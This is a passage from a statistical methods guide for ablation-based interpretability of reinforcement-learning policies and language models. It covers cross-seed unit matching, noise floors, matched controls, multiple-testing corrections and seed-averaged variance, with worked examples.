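4. Ablate whatever passes, and record how many units passed, including when the number is zero.

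Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic rule to find planning channels in five Sokoban networks. Mini and colleagues picked their 11 cheese channels by eye, so anyone repeating their experiment on other seeds would first need to write down a rule for picking them.

Matching units by role can succeed when matching individual neurons fails. *Position* (2026), a paper on why researchers should study training itself, cites a finding that high-level mechanisms stay the same across runs but the neurons involved vary considerably. It also cites evidence that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses are in different layers in different runs, so the search for a match should cover the whole network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) used role matching for "1-back" attention heads, defined as heads that attend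 to the preceding token, and compared their positions and development across seeds of four Pythia language models.

The method fails if the experimenter takes the highest-scoring channel without applying the cut-off, because even a network with no goal channel has a highest-scoring one. It is also unreliable when several units share a role. If 11 channels track the cheese, removing the best one may do little because ten remain, and a second network with a single cheese channel will seem to rely on it far more.

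A plausible score also does not guarantee that a unit matters. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) analysed a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. Two of its eight attention heads had output weights about as large as those of working heads, but removing them changed almost nothing. Defining a unit's role by the effect of removing it, as in "the channel whose removal makes the agent ignore the goal", makes the argument circular.

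### Comparing subspaces

Two networks can hold the same information but divide it differently among their units. Li and colleagues found signs of this in their image classifiers, where groups of units covered the same subspace (the set of patterns that mixtures of those units can produce) but the individual units differed. Unit-to-unit matching cannot succeed in that case, so the natural comparison is between subspaces.

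The standard method, orthogonal Procrustes, fits a rotation that maps one network's activations onto the other's. Let A and B be the two networks' tables of activations, with one row per observation, one column per dimension, and the column means subtracted.

1. Record A and B on the same observations.
2. Find the rotation R that makes BR as close as possible to A. If the singular value decomposition of BᵀA is UΣVᵀ, the answer is R = UVᵀ.
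3. Test R on new observations.
4. Carry a direction v from the first network to the second as Rv, and ablate each direction in its own network.

The test in step 3 matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, so it can fit a small set of observations that has no real structure in common.

McCann applied the method to the bracket-checking transformer and to nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would. After a single rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of their variance. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations. McCann concludes that the networks compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

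The evidence for matching *units* is weaker than these figures suggest. In the small transformer, random noise with the right mean and covariance also scored 94% to 98%, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are the same. A more direct test is whether an SAE feature is active on the same inputs in both networks. By this test, the average correlation in Pythia-70m was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. McCann also aligned the weights of the small transformers and compared the effects of removing each of ten components. Across pairs of seeds, these effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69.

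Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotation. McCann reports that nearly all SAE features had a close match in the other network's SAE before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) above 0.9 in Pythia-70m. If the coordinates were randomly rotated, the best match among about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions should have a similarity below 0.2. This may be because the SAEs had the same starting weights and stayed close to them, in which case the high similarity is weak evidence about the networks themselves.

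Rotation is also a less natural symmetry for many policies than for transformers. A transformer's layers can read from and write to the residual stream, their shared running total, in any coordinates. A ReLU layer acts on each unit separately, so rotating its activations generally changes the function, while reordering them does not.

RL researchers have combined parts of separately trained policies. *R3L* (2024) reports that connecting one policy's encoder, which processes the image, directly to another policy's controller, which chooses actions, fails even when only the training seed differs. It solves this by training both parts with observations represented by their similarity to a fixed set of reference observations. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead estimates a transformation between policies that are already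 trained, and uses it to combine encoders and controllers across seeds in a car-racing game. This is evidence that such a transformation can preserve the information the controller needs, but it does not show that any single unit in one policy has a counterpart in the other.

### Features from different sparse autoencoders

SAE features need matching even when there is only one policy, because a new analysis seed gives a new list of features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared still lay in a subspace that recurred, so the SAEs had apparently divided the same region in different ways.

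Each SAE feature has two directions, so comparing only one is not enough to establish a match. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if both directions give the same match and both similarities exceed 0.7. This criterion may still be too lenient for ablation. In one of the vision-encoder layers that Li studied, 208 of the 512 pairs with both similarities above 0.7 did not have nearly the same effect when removed.

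Li gives a formula that explains how this happens. Relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, the squared difference between what the two features add to the layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Li treats values up to 0.25 as a match. Two features with nearly parallel directions (c = 0.95), equal size (r = 1) and only moderately similar activity (ρ = 0.7) score 0.67, so they fail. This rule wrongly predicted the effect on the encoder's output for at most 1.3% of pairs in the main test, and it doesn't require running the later layers.

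Features can also persist through larger changes to the SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes tested, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. These comparisons, like those of Gerasimov and colleagues and of Li, hold the underlying network fixed, so they are not evidence about training seeds.

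### Summaries that need no matching

Many questions about a recipe don't require matching units across networks. An experimenter can sort the effects within each network by magnitude, then average the largest effects across networks, then the second-largest, and so on. In the two-unit example, both networks give the sorted list −10, 0, and so does the average. Other summaries include the number of units above the noise floor, the share of the total effect from the top five units, and the size of the smallest set of units that is enough for a task, as in He and colleagues' parity networks. Norton's count of active units in each Pong network is another.

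These summaries describe how a network distributes its work across units, but not what each unit does. Two policies can have identical curves even if the strongest unit detects enemies in one and walls in the other. The number of units above the noise floor also depends on where the floor is, so it helps to report the whole curve.

Sorting units by their measured effect can produce a convincing curve even when the measurements are only noise. If 64 units have no effect and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest apparent drop in return will average about 2.3. Networks tested on fewer episodes have larger errors and therefore steeper curves, so every network needs the same number of episodes. The sorted curve should also be compared with one made from measurements in which there is no effect to find.

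### Choosing units by their effect

The same arithmetic undermines the common shortcut of taking the unit with the largest measured effect in each network and averaging those effects over seeds. With 64 idle units per network and ten networks, the average would again be a drop of about 2.3, with a standard error of only about 0.14. Adding more seeds makes the false result look more certain, because every network contributes an error in the same direction. Estimates of real effects are inflated too, since the unit selected in each network tends to be one whose measurement happened to come out high.

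The solution is to choose the unit using one set of episodes and measure its effect using another. A unit that has no effect on the policy then has an expected measured effect of zero in the second set. The second set needs new episodes from both the intact and the ablated policy. If the intact policy scored unusually well by chance in the first set, removing any unit looked more harmful than it was, and reusing those intact episodes would carry part of that error into the new estimate.

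Li gives a small example of how much selection can matter. Among thousands of feature pairs, eight seemed to contradict the layer-based rule about the final output consistently in two sets of images. When Li tested these eight on a third set, only one of the disagreements persisted. By contrast, the total number of pairs with matching effects barely changed on new images, from 1,057 to 1,045 of 2,560 in one setting, because Li had matched the features by direction without looking at their effects.

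Pairing units across networks by the similarity of their ablation effects makes the between-seed variance look too small, because the pairs are chosen to agree. Matching on activity avoids this as long as the experimenter fixes the observations, the similarity measure and the threshold before running the ablations. If a unit is first chosen in one network for its large effect and then matched by activity in nine others, only the first network's estimate is inflated. The experimenter needs to re-estimate that effect on fresh episodes before including it in the average.

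## The noise floor within one trained network

In a policy with fixed weights, even a unit that plays no part in the behaviour under study can appear to have an effect. This noise floor has three sources:

| Source of the apparent effect | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Evaluation noise: the test episodes happened to go well or badly | Evaluate the same policy twice and compare the results |
| Disturbance: overwriting almost any unit changes behaviour somewhat | Overwrite other units that resemble the one under study |
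| Method noise: the result depends on the inputs, settings or hardware of the analysis | Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices |

Running more episodes reduces evaluation noise but not disturbance, because disturbance is a real effect of the intervention. With enough episodes, an experimenter will therefore find a "significant" effect for nearly every unit. These comparisons don't measure between-seed variance, because they all use the same network.

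### Evaluating the same policy twice

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten networks for each combination of three RL algorithms and five Atari games, then ran each network for 100 games. Scores varied widely even with the weights fixed. In Breakout, the scores of networks trained with PPO covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. In Q*bert, one algorithm's scores fell into two clusters, and the mean of 2,425 was among the least common scores. Another set of ten networks had very similar score distributions, so a researcher who ran each for only a few games could have mistaken evaluation noise for a difference between training seeds.

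Sharing starting states between the intact and ablated episodes reduces this noise. Let σ_I and σ_A be the standard deviations of the intact and ablated returns across starting states, and let ρ be the correlation between the two returns from the same starting state. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and averaging over m independent starting states divides it by m. The standard error of the measured effect is therefore

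SE = √[(σ_I² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Iσ_A) / m].

If the two conditions use separate starting states, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. If σ_I and σ_A are equal, matching the precision of paired episodes takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many unpaired episodes, which is twice as many at ρ = 0.5 and ten times as many at ρ = 0.9.

In the earlier example, the intact returns were 10, 4 and 7 and the ablated returns were 8, 4 and 3. The variances are 9 and 7 and the covariance is 6, so the differences have a variance of 9 + 7 − 12 = 4 and the standard error is √(4/3), or about 1.15. Without pairing, the standard error would be √(16/3), or about 2.31, and reducing it to the paired value would take four times as many episodes. In practice, dividing the standard deviation of the m differences by √m gives the same answer without estimating ρ. The measured effect of −2 is less than two standard errors from zero,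 so three episodes are not enough to establish it.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured how much pairing reduced variance in a simulated economy in which a government learns its tax policy. Sharma compared versions with and without a basic income over 22 shared seeds, and their outcomes had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it. The formula is the same for paired episodes, but the reduction may differ in size because each of Sharma's seeds fixed a whole training run. If the correlation is negative, pairing increases the standard error.

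### Why paired episodes drift apart

The correlation between two paired episodes depends on how long they stay alike. If they share a starting state and random draws, they are identical until the ablation changes an action. After that, their returns can diverge quickly.

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) slightly shifted the starting state of a simulated walking robot in one direction, using a deterministic policy and an environment with no randomness. The total reward varied greatly with the size of the shift, although the policy performed well on average. Zeroing an irrelevant unit can have a similar effect, because in continuous control nearly any change in the activations alters the action a little from the first step. A single pair of episodes, one with the unit zeroed and one without, can therefore differ greatly even if the average effect is zero.

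Two episodes with the same seed can also stop receiving the same random draws. If the environment and the policy share one random number generator, a single extra draw in one episode shifts every later draw. Reseeding separate generators at each time step prevents this, though the states will still diverge once the actions differ.

In a deterministic system, replaying the same starting states gives identical returns, so evaluation noise appears to be zero. But other starting states would have given a different average return, and an estimate of evaluation noise has to include that variation.

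### A noise floor from resampling

The bootstrap estimates this variation without running new episodes. It draws from the existing test cases at random, with replacement, to form a new set of the same size, so some cases appear several times and others not at all.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used the bootstrap to set a noise floor for circuits in language models. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness,

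(C − E) / (F − E),

where F is the full model's score on the task, C is the score with only the circuit working normally, and E is the score with every component ablated. A circuit that does as well as the full model has a faithfulness of 1, or 100 points. They calculated the floor as follows:

1. Draw two bootstrap resamples of the 200 test prompts.
2. Compute the circuit's faithfulness on each and take the absolute difference.
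3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The 95th percentile of the differences is the noise floor.

Across 49 combinations of model and task version, the floor ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 points, with a median of 5.6. If the errors are roughly normal, the floor is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the standard error of a single estimate, so the median corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. Rai and colleagues then tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also worked on another, and counted a failure only when the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two versions' floors. Of 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

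They excluded one further pair because its floor was about 122 points. In one version, the fully ablated model scored almost as well as the intact one, so F − E was close to zero and dividing by it magnified small fluctuations. The same can happen in RL when an experimenter reports an ablation effect as a share of the gap in return between the trained policy and a random one. If the trained policy barely beats the random one, the raw difference in return is safer to report.

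For a policy, the bootstrap should resample starting states, keeping both episodes from each state together. Time steps are not independent, so resampling them individually would make the noise floor far too low. The bootstrap captures variation only from the parts of the analysis that the experimenter repeats on each resample. Rai and colleagues kept each circuit fixed, so their floor does not include the chance that different prompts would have led them to a different circuit.

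### Matched controls

An effect well above evaluation noise may still have nothing to do with the unit's supposed role, and arise only because the intervention gives later layers unusual input. The usual check is a matched control, which applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen units in the same layer with activations of similar size. In the Sokoban experiments, random vectors redirected the agent's own route in 27.8% of cases, so a 30% success rate with the probe's vectors would have been very weak evidence that those vectors had a specific effect.

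The most detailed tests come from language models. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave GPT-2 small a sequence of four words followed by the first three again, and measured the log-probability it assigned to the missing fourth word. Huang ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads on 100 examples, then retested the five with the largest effects on another 100. Ablating one of these five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which corresponds to a drop of about a third in the probability of the right word.

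Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads averaged 0.051. No set of either kind reached 0.412. These controls needed no extra runs of the model, because Huang had already measured every head individually. An experimenter who has ablated every unit of a policy can run the same controls.

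Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ablated groups of heads together in two language models. The smaller model had to recall a code word from earlier in a text, and the larger one had to continue a repeated pattern. In the smaller model, Xu selected four first-layer heads by how their outputs changed during training, without looking at ablation effects. The control heads came from the same layers as the selected ones.

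| Model and task | Intact accuracy | Selected heads ablated | Control heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters, code word | 84.3% | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| Same model, harder version | 22.1% | 12.9% | 34.0% |
| 124 million parameters, repeated pattern | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |

The first row is close to ideal, since the control had almost no effect. In the larger model, however, ablating the control heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, over a third of the loss from ablating the selected heads. On the harder code-word task, ablating control heads improved accuracy by half. So in the RL ablations where removing units raised the return, the improvement need not mean that those units were competing with others. Each control figure in the table comes from a single set of heads, so unlike Huang's 1,000 draws, it doesn't show how much results vary between control sets.

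### Reproducible features that fail the control

A unit can recur every time the analysis is repeated and still have no more effect than its matched control. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (Fujisawa and Kondo, 2026) compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned by RL on mathematics. It used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of two models at once, to find features much stronger in one model than in the other. These features recurred across crosscoder seeds, but in 100 paired ablations, removing them had no detectably more specific effect on the mathematics task than removing random features of similar magnitude.

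Fujisawa and Kondo also compared the original model with itself, so there was no real difference to find. When both sides received identical activations, none of 12 crosscoders produced such features. When the two sides received different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the real comparison, and these were about as stable across seeds. Stability across analysis seeds therefore shows that a method responds consistently to something in its data, which may be only a difference between two samples. A hundred ablations could miss a small effect, so they do not prove that the original features were useless. One of the models was trained with RL, but both are language models, and nobody has published the same test on a game-playing or robot policy.

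Beating a matched control doesn't show that an effect is specific to one behaviour either. Huang subtracted the chosen heads' effect on an arithmetic task from their effect on the copying task, and compared the result with the same difference for random heads. The evidence that the difference was larger for the chosen heads was suggestive in the main experiment (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The heads clearly mattered for copying, but they may have mattered for many other tasks too. For a policy, the equivalent check is whether ablating a supposed "enemy detector" hurts performance more in levels with enemies than in levels without them.

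A matched control also does not rule out an artificial mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models and kept them inactive on all the normal test prompts. Some interventions then produced the expected answer through those pathways, and checks for unusual values in the altered activations often did worse than chance at detecting this. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem, so it may be uncommon in practice.

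### Random networks as a control

Another approach is to run the whole analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper proposes comparing each finding with the results from B copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is

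p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

In one test, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words, so a probe can succeed even if the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

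This control also suits probes and feature-finding methods for policies, since an untrained policy still passes on information about its observations. It is less useful for ablations measured by return. An untrained policy often scores close to the minimum, so ablating its units cannot lower the return by much, and almost any effect in a trained policy will look large by comparison. Ablating matched units in the trained network is a stricter test. The paper also suggests randomizing only one block of the network or using a partly trained checkpoint, which would leave the policy with some return that ablation could reduce.

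### How much the method itself varies

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured method noise in three language models. They studied circuit discovery, in which a program scores each connection (edge) between components by its effect on the output, averages the scores over a set of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. When the effects were calculated exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. When the effects were estimated from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

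This variation isn't necessarily error, because an edge may matter more for some prompts than for others. Averaging also reduces it quickly. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. The greater problem is the cut-off, which turns a small difference in score into the presence or absence of an edge.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the discovery process on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrasing figure leaves out one of the three tasks. They tentatively suggest requiring an average of at least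 0.8 under the bootstrap before calling a circuit stable, well above the 0.561 for their own circuits.

Changing the settings had a greater effect than changing the data. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, different ways of averaging the scores and replacing activations gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (an index of 0.086). The two circuits reproduced the model's answers almost equally well, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. On another task, changing the gradient method reduced the index to 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14.

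A better estimator can remove part of this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes CEAP, which changes the input in small steps and adds up the gradients. The standard method weights the gradients from all steps equally, while CEAP weights each one by how much the edge's activation changes during that step. Across different samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found with the standard method, and often more.

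Wu and colleagues also found that differently worded prompts activate different circuits within one model. More data cannot remove this variation, because there is no single circuit to estimate. Similarly, a policy might use a unit only in levels with enemies. An average over all levels would then not accurately describe levels with enemies or levels without them.

### Estimates that disagree with measurements

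A method can also give a consistent answer that is wrong. McCann compared gradient estimates with measured ablations for ten components in each of five toy transformers trained with different seeds. The correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. With only ten components, 95% of correlations between unrelated numbers fall between about −0.63 and 0.63, so the negative values are weak evidence that the estimates point the wrong way. They do show that the estimates could not replace the measurements. In the language model Pythia-70m, the correlation over six blocks was 0.05.

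McCann attributes the failure to gradients becoming small and noisy once training has converged. Averaging the gradient over 32 points between the ablated and original activation, a method called integrated gradients, raised the correlation above 0.999 in the toy transformers and to 0.98 in Pythia-70m. This agreement is mathematically guaranteed as the number of points grows, so it confirms that the calculation works but adds no evidence about what the components do.

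Coding errors can be just as damaging. Huang found that an existing program for ablating attention heads zeroed part of the attention block's output after the model had mixed the heads together. The effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a corrected version, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. Repeating the faulty analysis would have given the same wrong ranking. A simple test can catch this error by ablating one head and checking that, just before the mixing step, its values are zero and those of all the other heads are unchanged. The faulty program fails this test because it leaves the chosen head's values as they were.

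Hardware can change the result even when the weights and code are the same, because a rounding difference can change which action a policy selects when two actions have nearly equal scores. Running the intact policy on each machine with the same starting states and evaluation seeds measures this effect directly.

### Testing many units at once

Suppose a layer has 256 units and none has an effect. If the experimenter tests each at the 5% level, about 13 will appear significant by chance (256 × 0.05 = 12.8). If the tests are independent, the probability that none appears significant is about two in a million. The tests usually share intact episodes, so their errors are correlated. If the intact policy happens to do unusually well in those episodes, every ablation looks harmful, and far more than 13 units may appear significant.

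The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each unit then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/256, or about 0.0002. A test based on 1,000 random control draws cannot give a p-value below about 0.001. Reaching 0.0002 takes at least 5,119 draws per unit.

Comparing every unit with the largest effect that chance would produce avoids this problem and takes the correlations into account:

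1. Divide each unit's measured effect by its standard error.
2. For each starting state, toss a coin. On heads, reverse the sign of the difference between ablated and intact return, for all units together.
3. Recalculate the standardized effects and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times. A unit passes if its standardized effect exceeds the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

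The coin tosses work because an idle unit's ablated and intact episodes are interchangeable, so the sign of their difference is arbitrary. Reversing the signs for all units together preserves the correlation between units. For 256 independent idle units, the threshold is about 3.7 standard errors, compared with about 2 for a single unit chosen in advance. Step 1 divides by the standard error because ablating some units makes the policy more erratic than ablating others. Clary and colleagues make the same point about choosing between whole networks, where picking the highest score favours the most variable network over the best one.

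This threshold accounts only for evaluation noise. To account for disturbance as well, the experimenter can replace the coin tosses with sets of 256 matched random directions and record the largest effect in each set.

Controlling the chance of even one false positive suits a claim that a particular unit matters, but it may be too strict for choosing a list of units to study further. False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false positives in the list. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with qk/U, where U is the number of units and q is the acceptable share. It accepts the unit with the last p-value below its limit and all units before it. With 256 units and q = 10%, the limit for the twentieth p-value is 0.0078. If that is the last p-value below its limit, the list contains 20 units, of which about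 two may be false positives.

### When the return cannot move

Limits on the return can make a harmful ablation look harmless. Pong scores cannot fall below −21, so ablating a policy that already scores −21 cannot lower its score, and two ablations that both lead to −21 look equally damaging. At the other extreme, a policy may complete its task so easily that it can lose some ability without failing.

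If a policy succeeds in all 100 episodes both with and without a unit, the measured effect and its standard error are both zero, even though the true failure rate in either condition could be as high as about 3%.

Huang encountered both limits in GPT-2 small, which scored 99.5% on the copying task and 0% on arithmetic. Accuracy on arithmetic could not fall further, and accuracy on copying would not change if the model became less confident but kept the same top answer. The log-probability of the correct answer could still change on both tasks. The equivalent for a policy is to measure action probabilities in a fixed set of states, although a change in these probabilities may not affect the return. Harder starting states also help, as long as the experimenter chooses them using separate episodes. Otherwise, some states will count as hard only because the intact policy was unlucky there, and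 its return from them will tend to rise on the next attempt.

### When another unit does the same job

Single-unit ablation can miss a feature that a policy depends on when several units carry it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Zeroing either node alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. Zeroing both makes the output 0 for either input. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, so adding activity can reveal a dependence that single-unit ablation misses.

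Xu's smaller language model shows the same pattern less clearly. Ablating the four selected heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6. Ablating them together lowered it by 69.2 points. A researcher who tested only single heads might have dismissed the two with the smallest effects.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) examined a unit in a language model that distinguished common function words from content words. Ablating the unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, including every unit's contribution to it, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. The ratio shows that this direction mattered more than a random one, but not how large its effect was, since removing a random direction may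 barely change the loss.

If ablating a single unit has no detectable effect, the policy can manage without that unit but may still use the feature it encodes. Testing groups of units can show whether it does, but this requires many more tests. A layer of 256 units contains 32,640 pairs, and if none of them had any effect, about 1,600 would still appear significant at the 5% level. Grouping units in advance, for instance by how similar their activity is, keeps the number of tests manageable.

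## Variation between training runs, and when an average misleads

A noise floor helps an experimenter judge whether a unit matters in one network. To learn how much the unit matters across networks trained with the same recipe, the experimenter has to measure its effect in several of them and combine the results, usually by seed averaging (taking the mean over training seeds). The number of networks limits how precise that mean can be, and for some recipes the mean isn't close to the effect in any of the individual networks.

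### The variance of a seed-averaged effect

Suppose an experimenter trains K networks, finds the matching unit u in each, and measures its effect with m pairs of ablated and intact episodes. The measured effect in the network from seed s has three parts:

d̂(s,u) = μ + b_s + e_s.

Here μ is the average true effect over all the networks the recipe could produce, b_s is the difference between this network's true effect and μ, and e_s is the measurement error. The variance of b_s is the between-seed variance, σ_B². The variance of e_s is σ_E²/m, where σ_E² is the evaluation variance for a single pair of episodes. The two parts vary independently, so their variances add, and averaging over K independent networks divides the sum by K:

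Var(mean effect) = (σ_B² + σ_E²/m) / K.

Running more episodes (increasing m) shrinks only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below σ_B²/K. Lowering that limit requires more training runs.

Matching errors add to σ_B². If the matching procedure picks the wrong unit in two networks out of ten, the measured effects will vary across seeds even when the right unit always has the same effect.

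The formula also assumes that each network has its own test episodes. If the experimenter tests every network from the same m starting states, and the unit happens to matter more than usual in those states, the measured effect will be too large in all K networks. That part of the error shrinks as m grows, but not as K grows. Drawing new starting states for each network avoids the problem.

### Five seeds, worked through

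In an invented example, ablating a unit lowers the return by 12, 9, 14, 1 and 11 points in five networks trained from different seeds. Each figure has a standard error of 1.5 from the test episodes. The mean is 9.4. The squared deviations from it add up to 101.2, so the variance across seeds is 101.2/4 = 25.3 and the standard error of the mean is √(25.3/5) = 2.25. The t value for four degrees of freedom is 2.776, so the 95% confidence interval is 9.4 ± 2.776 × 2.25, or 3.2 to 15.6.

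A common mistake is to pool the episodes from all five networks and treat each one as an independent observation. The standard error is then 1.5/√5 = 0.67, and the interval narrows to 8.1–10.7.

| Calculation | Standard error of the mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Networks as replicates | 2.25 | 3.2 to 15.6 |
| Episodes as replicates | 0.67 | 8.1 to 10.7 |
| Networks as replicates, unlimited episodes | 2.15 | 3.4 to 15.4 |

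Statisticians call this mistake pseudo-replication. The narrow interval is correct for the average effect in these five networks, but it leaves out the variation across seeds. If that variance really is 25.3, intervals calculated this way will contain the recipe's true mean only about 44% of the time. More episodes make the mistake worse. With 100 times as many, the mistaken interval would be 9.3 to 9.5, while the correct one would hardly change.

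The variance of 25.3 includes evaluation noise, so an estimate of the between-seed variance has to subtract it:

σ̂_B² = (variance of the measured effects) − (average squared standard error) = 25.3 − 2.25 = 23.05.

The standard deviation of the true effect across networks is therefore about 4.8, with a 95% interval from about 2.6 to 14.4 if the effects follow a normal distribution. The subtraction can give a negative number, as it would here if each standard error were 6. The usual estimate is then zero, which means that evaluation noise could account for all the observed spread, although the networks may still differ.

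To test whether the seeds differ, the experimenter can divide the sum of squared deviations by the squared standard error. Here that gives 101.2/2.25 ≈ 45. If all five networks had the same true effect, the result would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time.

### Variation that remains without evaluation noise

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, eliminated evaluation noise. The agent had to walk to a given square on an 8×8 grid within 16 steps. Neither the game nor the trained policy was random, so Dash could test all 4,032 combinations of start and goal. Twenty networks trained with the same recipe succeeded in 44% of cases on average, but individual networks ranged from 26% to 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Since σ_E²/m is zero here, all of that spread is between-seed variance.

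The 95% interval for the recipe's success rate is about 38% to 50%. Treating the 80,640 episodes as independent would narrow it to less than half a percentage point either side of 44%.

The choice of replicate matters when comparing training recipes. Dash also trained 20 networks that practised more often on goals near the edge, and they averaged 46%. That two-point gain is about eight standard errors if episodes are the replicates, but half a standard error if networks are. Dash measured whole policies here, but the same arithmetic applies to a per-unit effect.

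### Why checkpoints are not extra seeds

Saved checkpoints look like a cheap source of additional networks. But two checkpoints of one run share their initial weights and all their early experience, so they tend to share the same b_s. If an experimenter measures c checkpoints in each of K runs, and effects from the same run have a correlation of r, the measurements are worth about

Kc / (1 + (c − 1)r)

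independent networks. When r is 1, this equals K, however many checkpoints there are.

Norton repeated the ablation at 47 checkpoints, spread over about 1.5 billion training steps, for the three Pong networks with 5, 7 and 11 active units. The number of active units settled within the first 15 to 30 million steps and hardly changed after that. Removing the active units gave the minimum score at all 47 checkpoints.

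Treating the 47 checkpoints as separate networks gives an interval of about 6.9 to 8.4 for the recipe's average number of active units. The three actual training runs give an interval of 0.1 to 15.3, which barely narrows down the average. The checkpoints can still show when the pattern forms. Norton found that it was in place 35 to 105 million steps before the agents began to win, depending on the seed.

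### A pattern that points in different directions

When networks share a pattern but differ in where it appears, averaging across them hides the pattern, even though the variance formula still gives the precision of the mean. The best example in RL is in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026).

The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on an open 11×11 grid. It can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese at step T earns a reward of 0.98^(T−1), so reaching it on the tenth step earns about 0.83. In the main experiment on seeds, the mouse and the cheese each started on a random square, so no direction had a special role in the task.

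Elliott and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks nevertheless treated some directions differently inside. They used a quantity called a susceptibility, which measures how strongly one layer's complexity depends on one starting position. The calculation begins with the trained weights and makes many small random changes, favouring those that do little harm. A layer counts as complex if changing its weights quickly increases the regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible return. The susceptibility is the rate at which this complexity changes as one starting position becomes more common. Roughly,

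χ_C(s₀) = (1/nβ) · d/dh E_h[G(w) − G(w*)], at h = 0.

Here C is the layer, s₀ is the starting position, and h is the share of episodes moved to start there. G is the regret, w* is the trained weights, and w is a sampled set of weights that differs from w* only in layer C. The constant nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low regret. A negative susceptibility means that more episodes from s₀ would make the layer simpler, which Elliott and colleagues read as a sign that the network has a simpler way of dealing with positions like s₀. They can estimate the susceptibility from the sampled weights, so the method needs no retraining.

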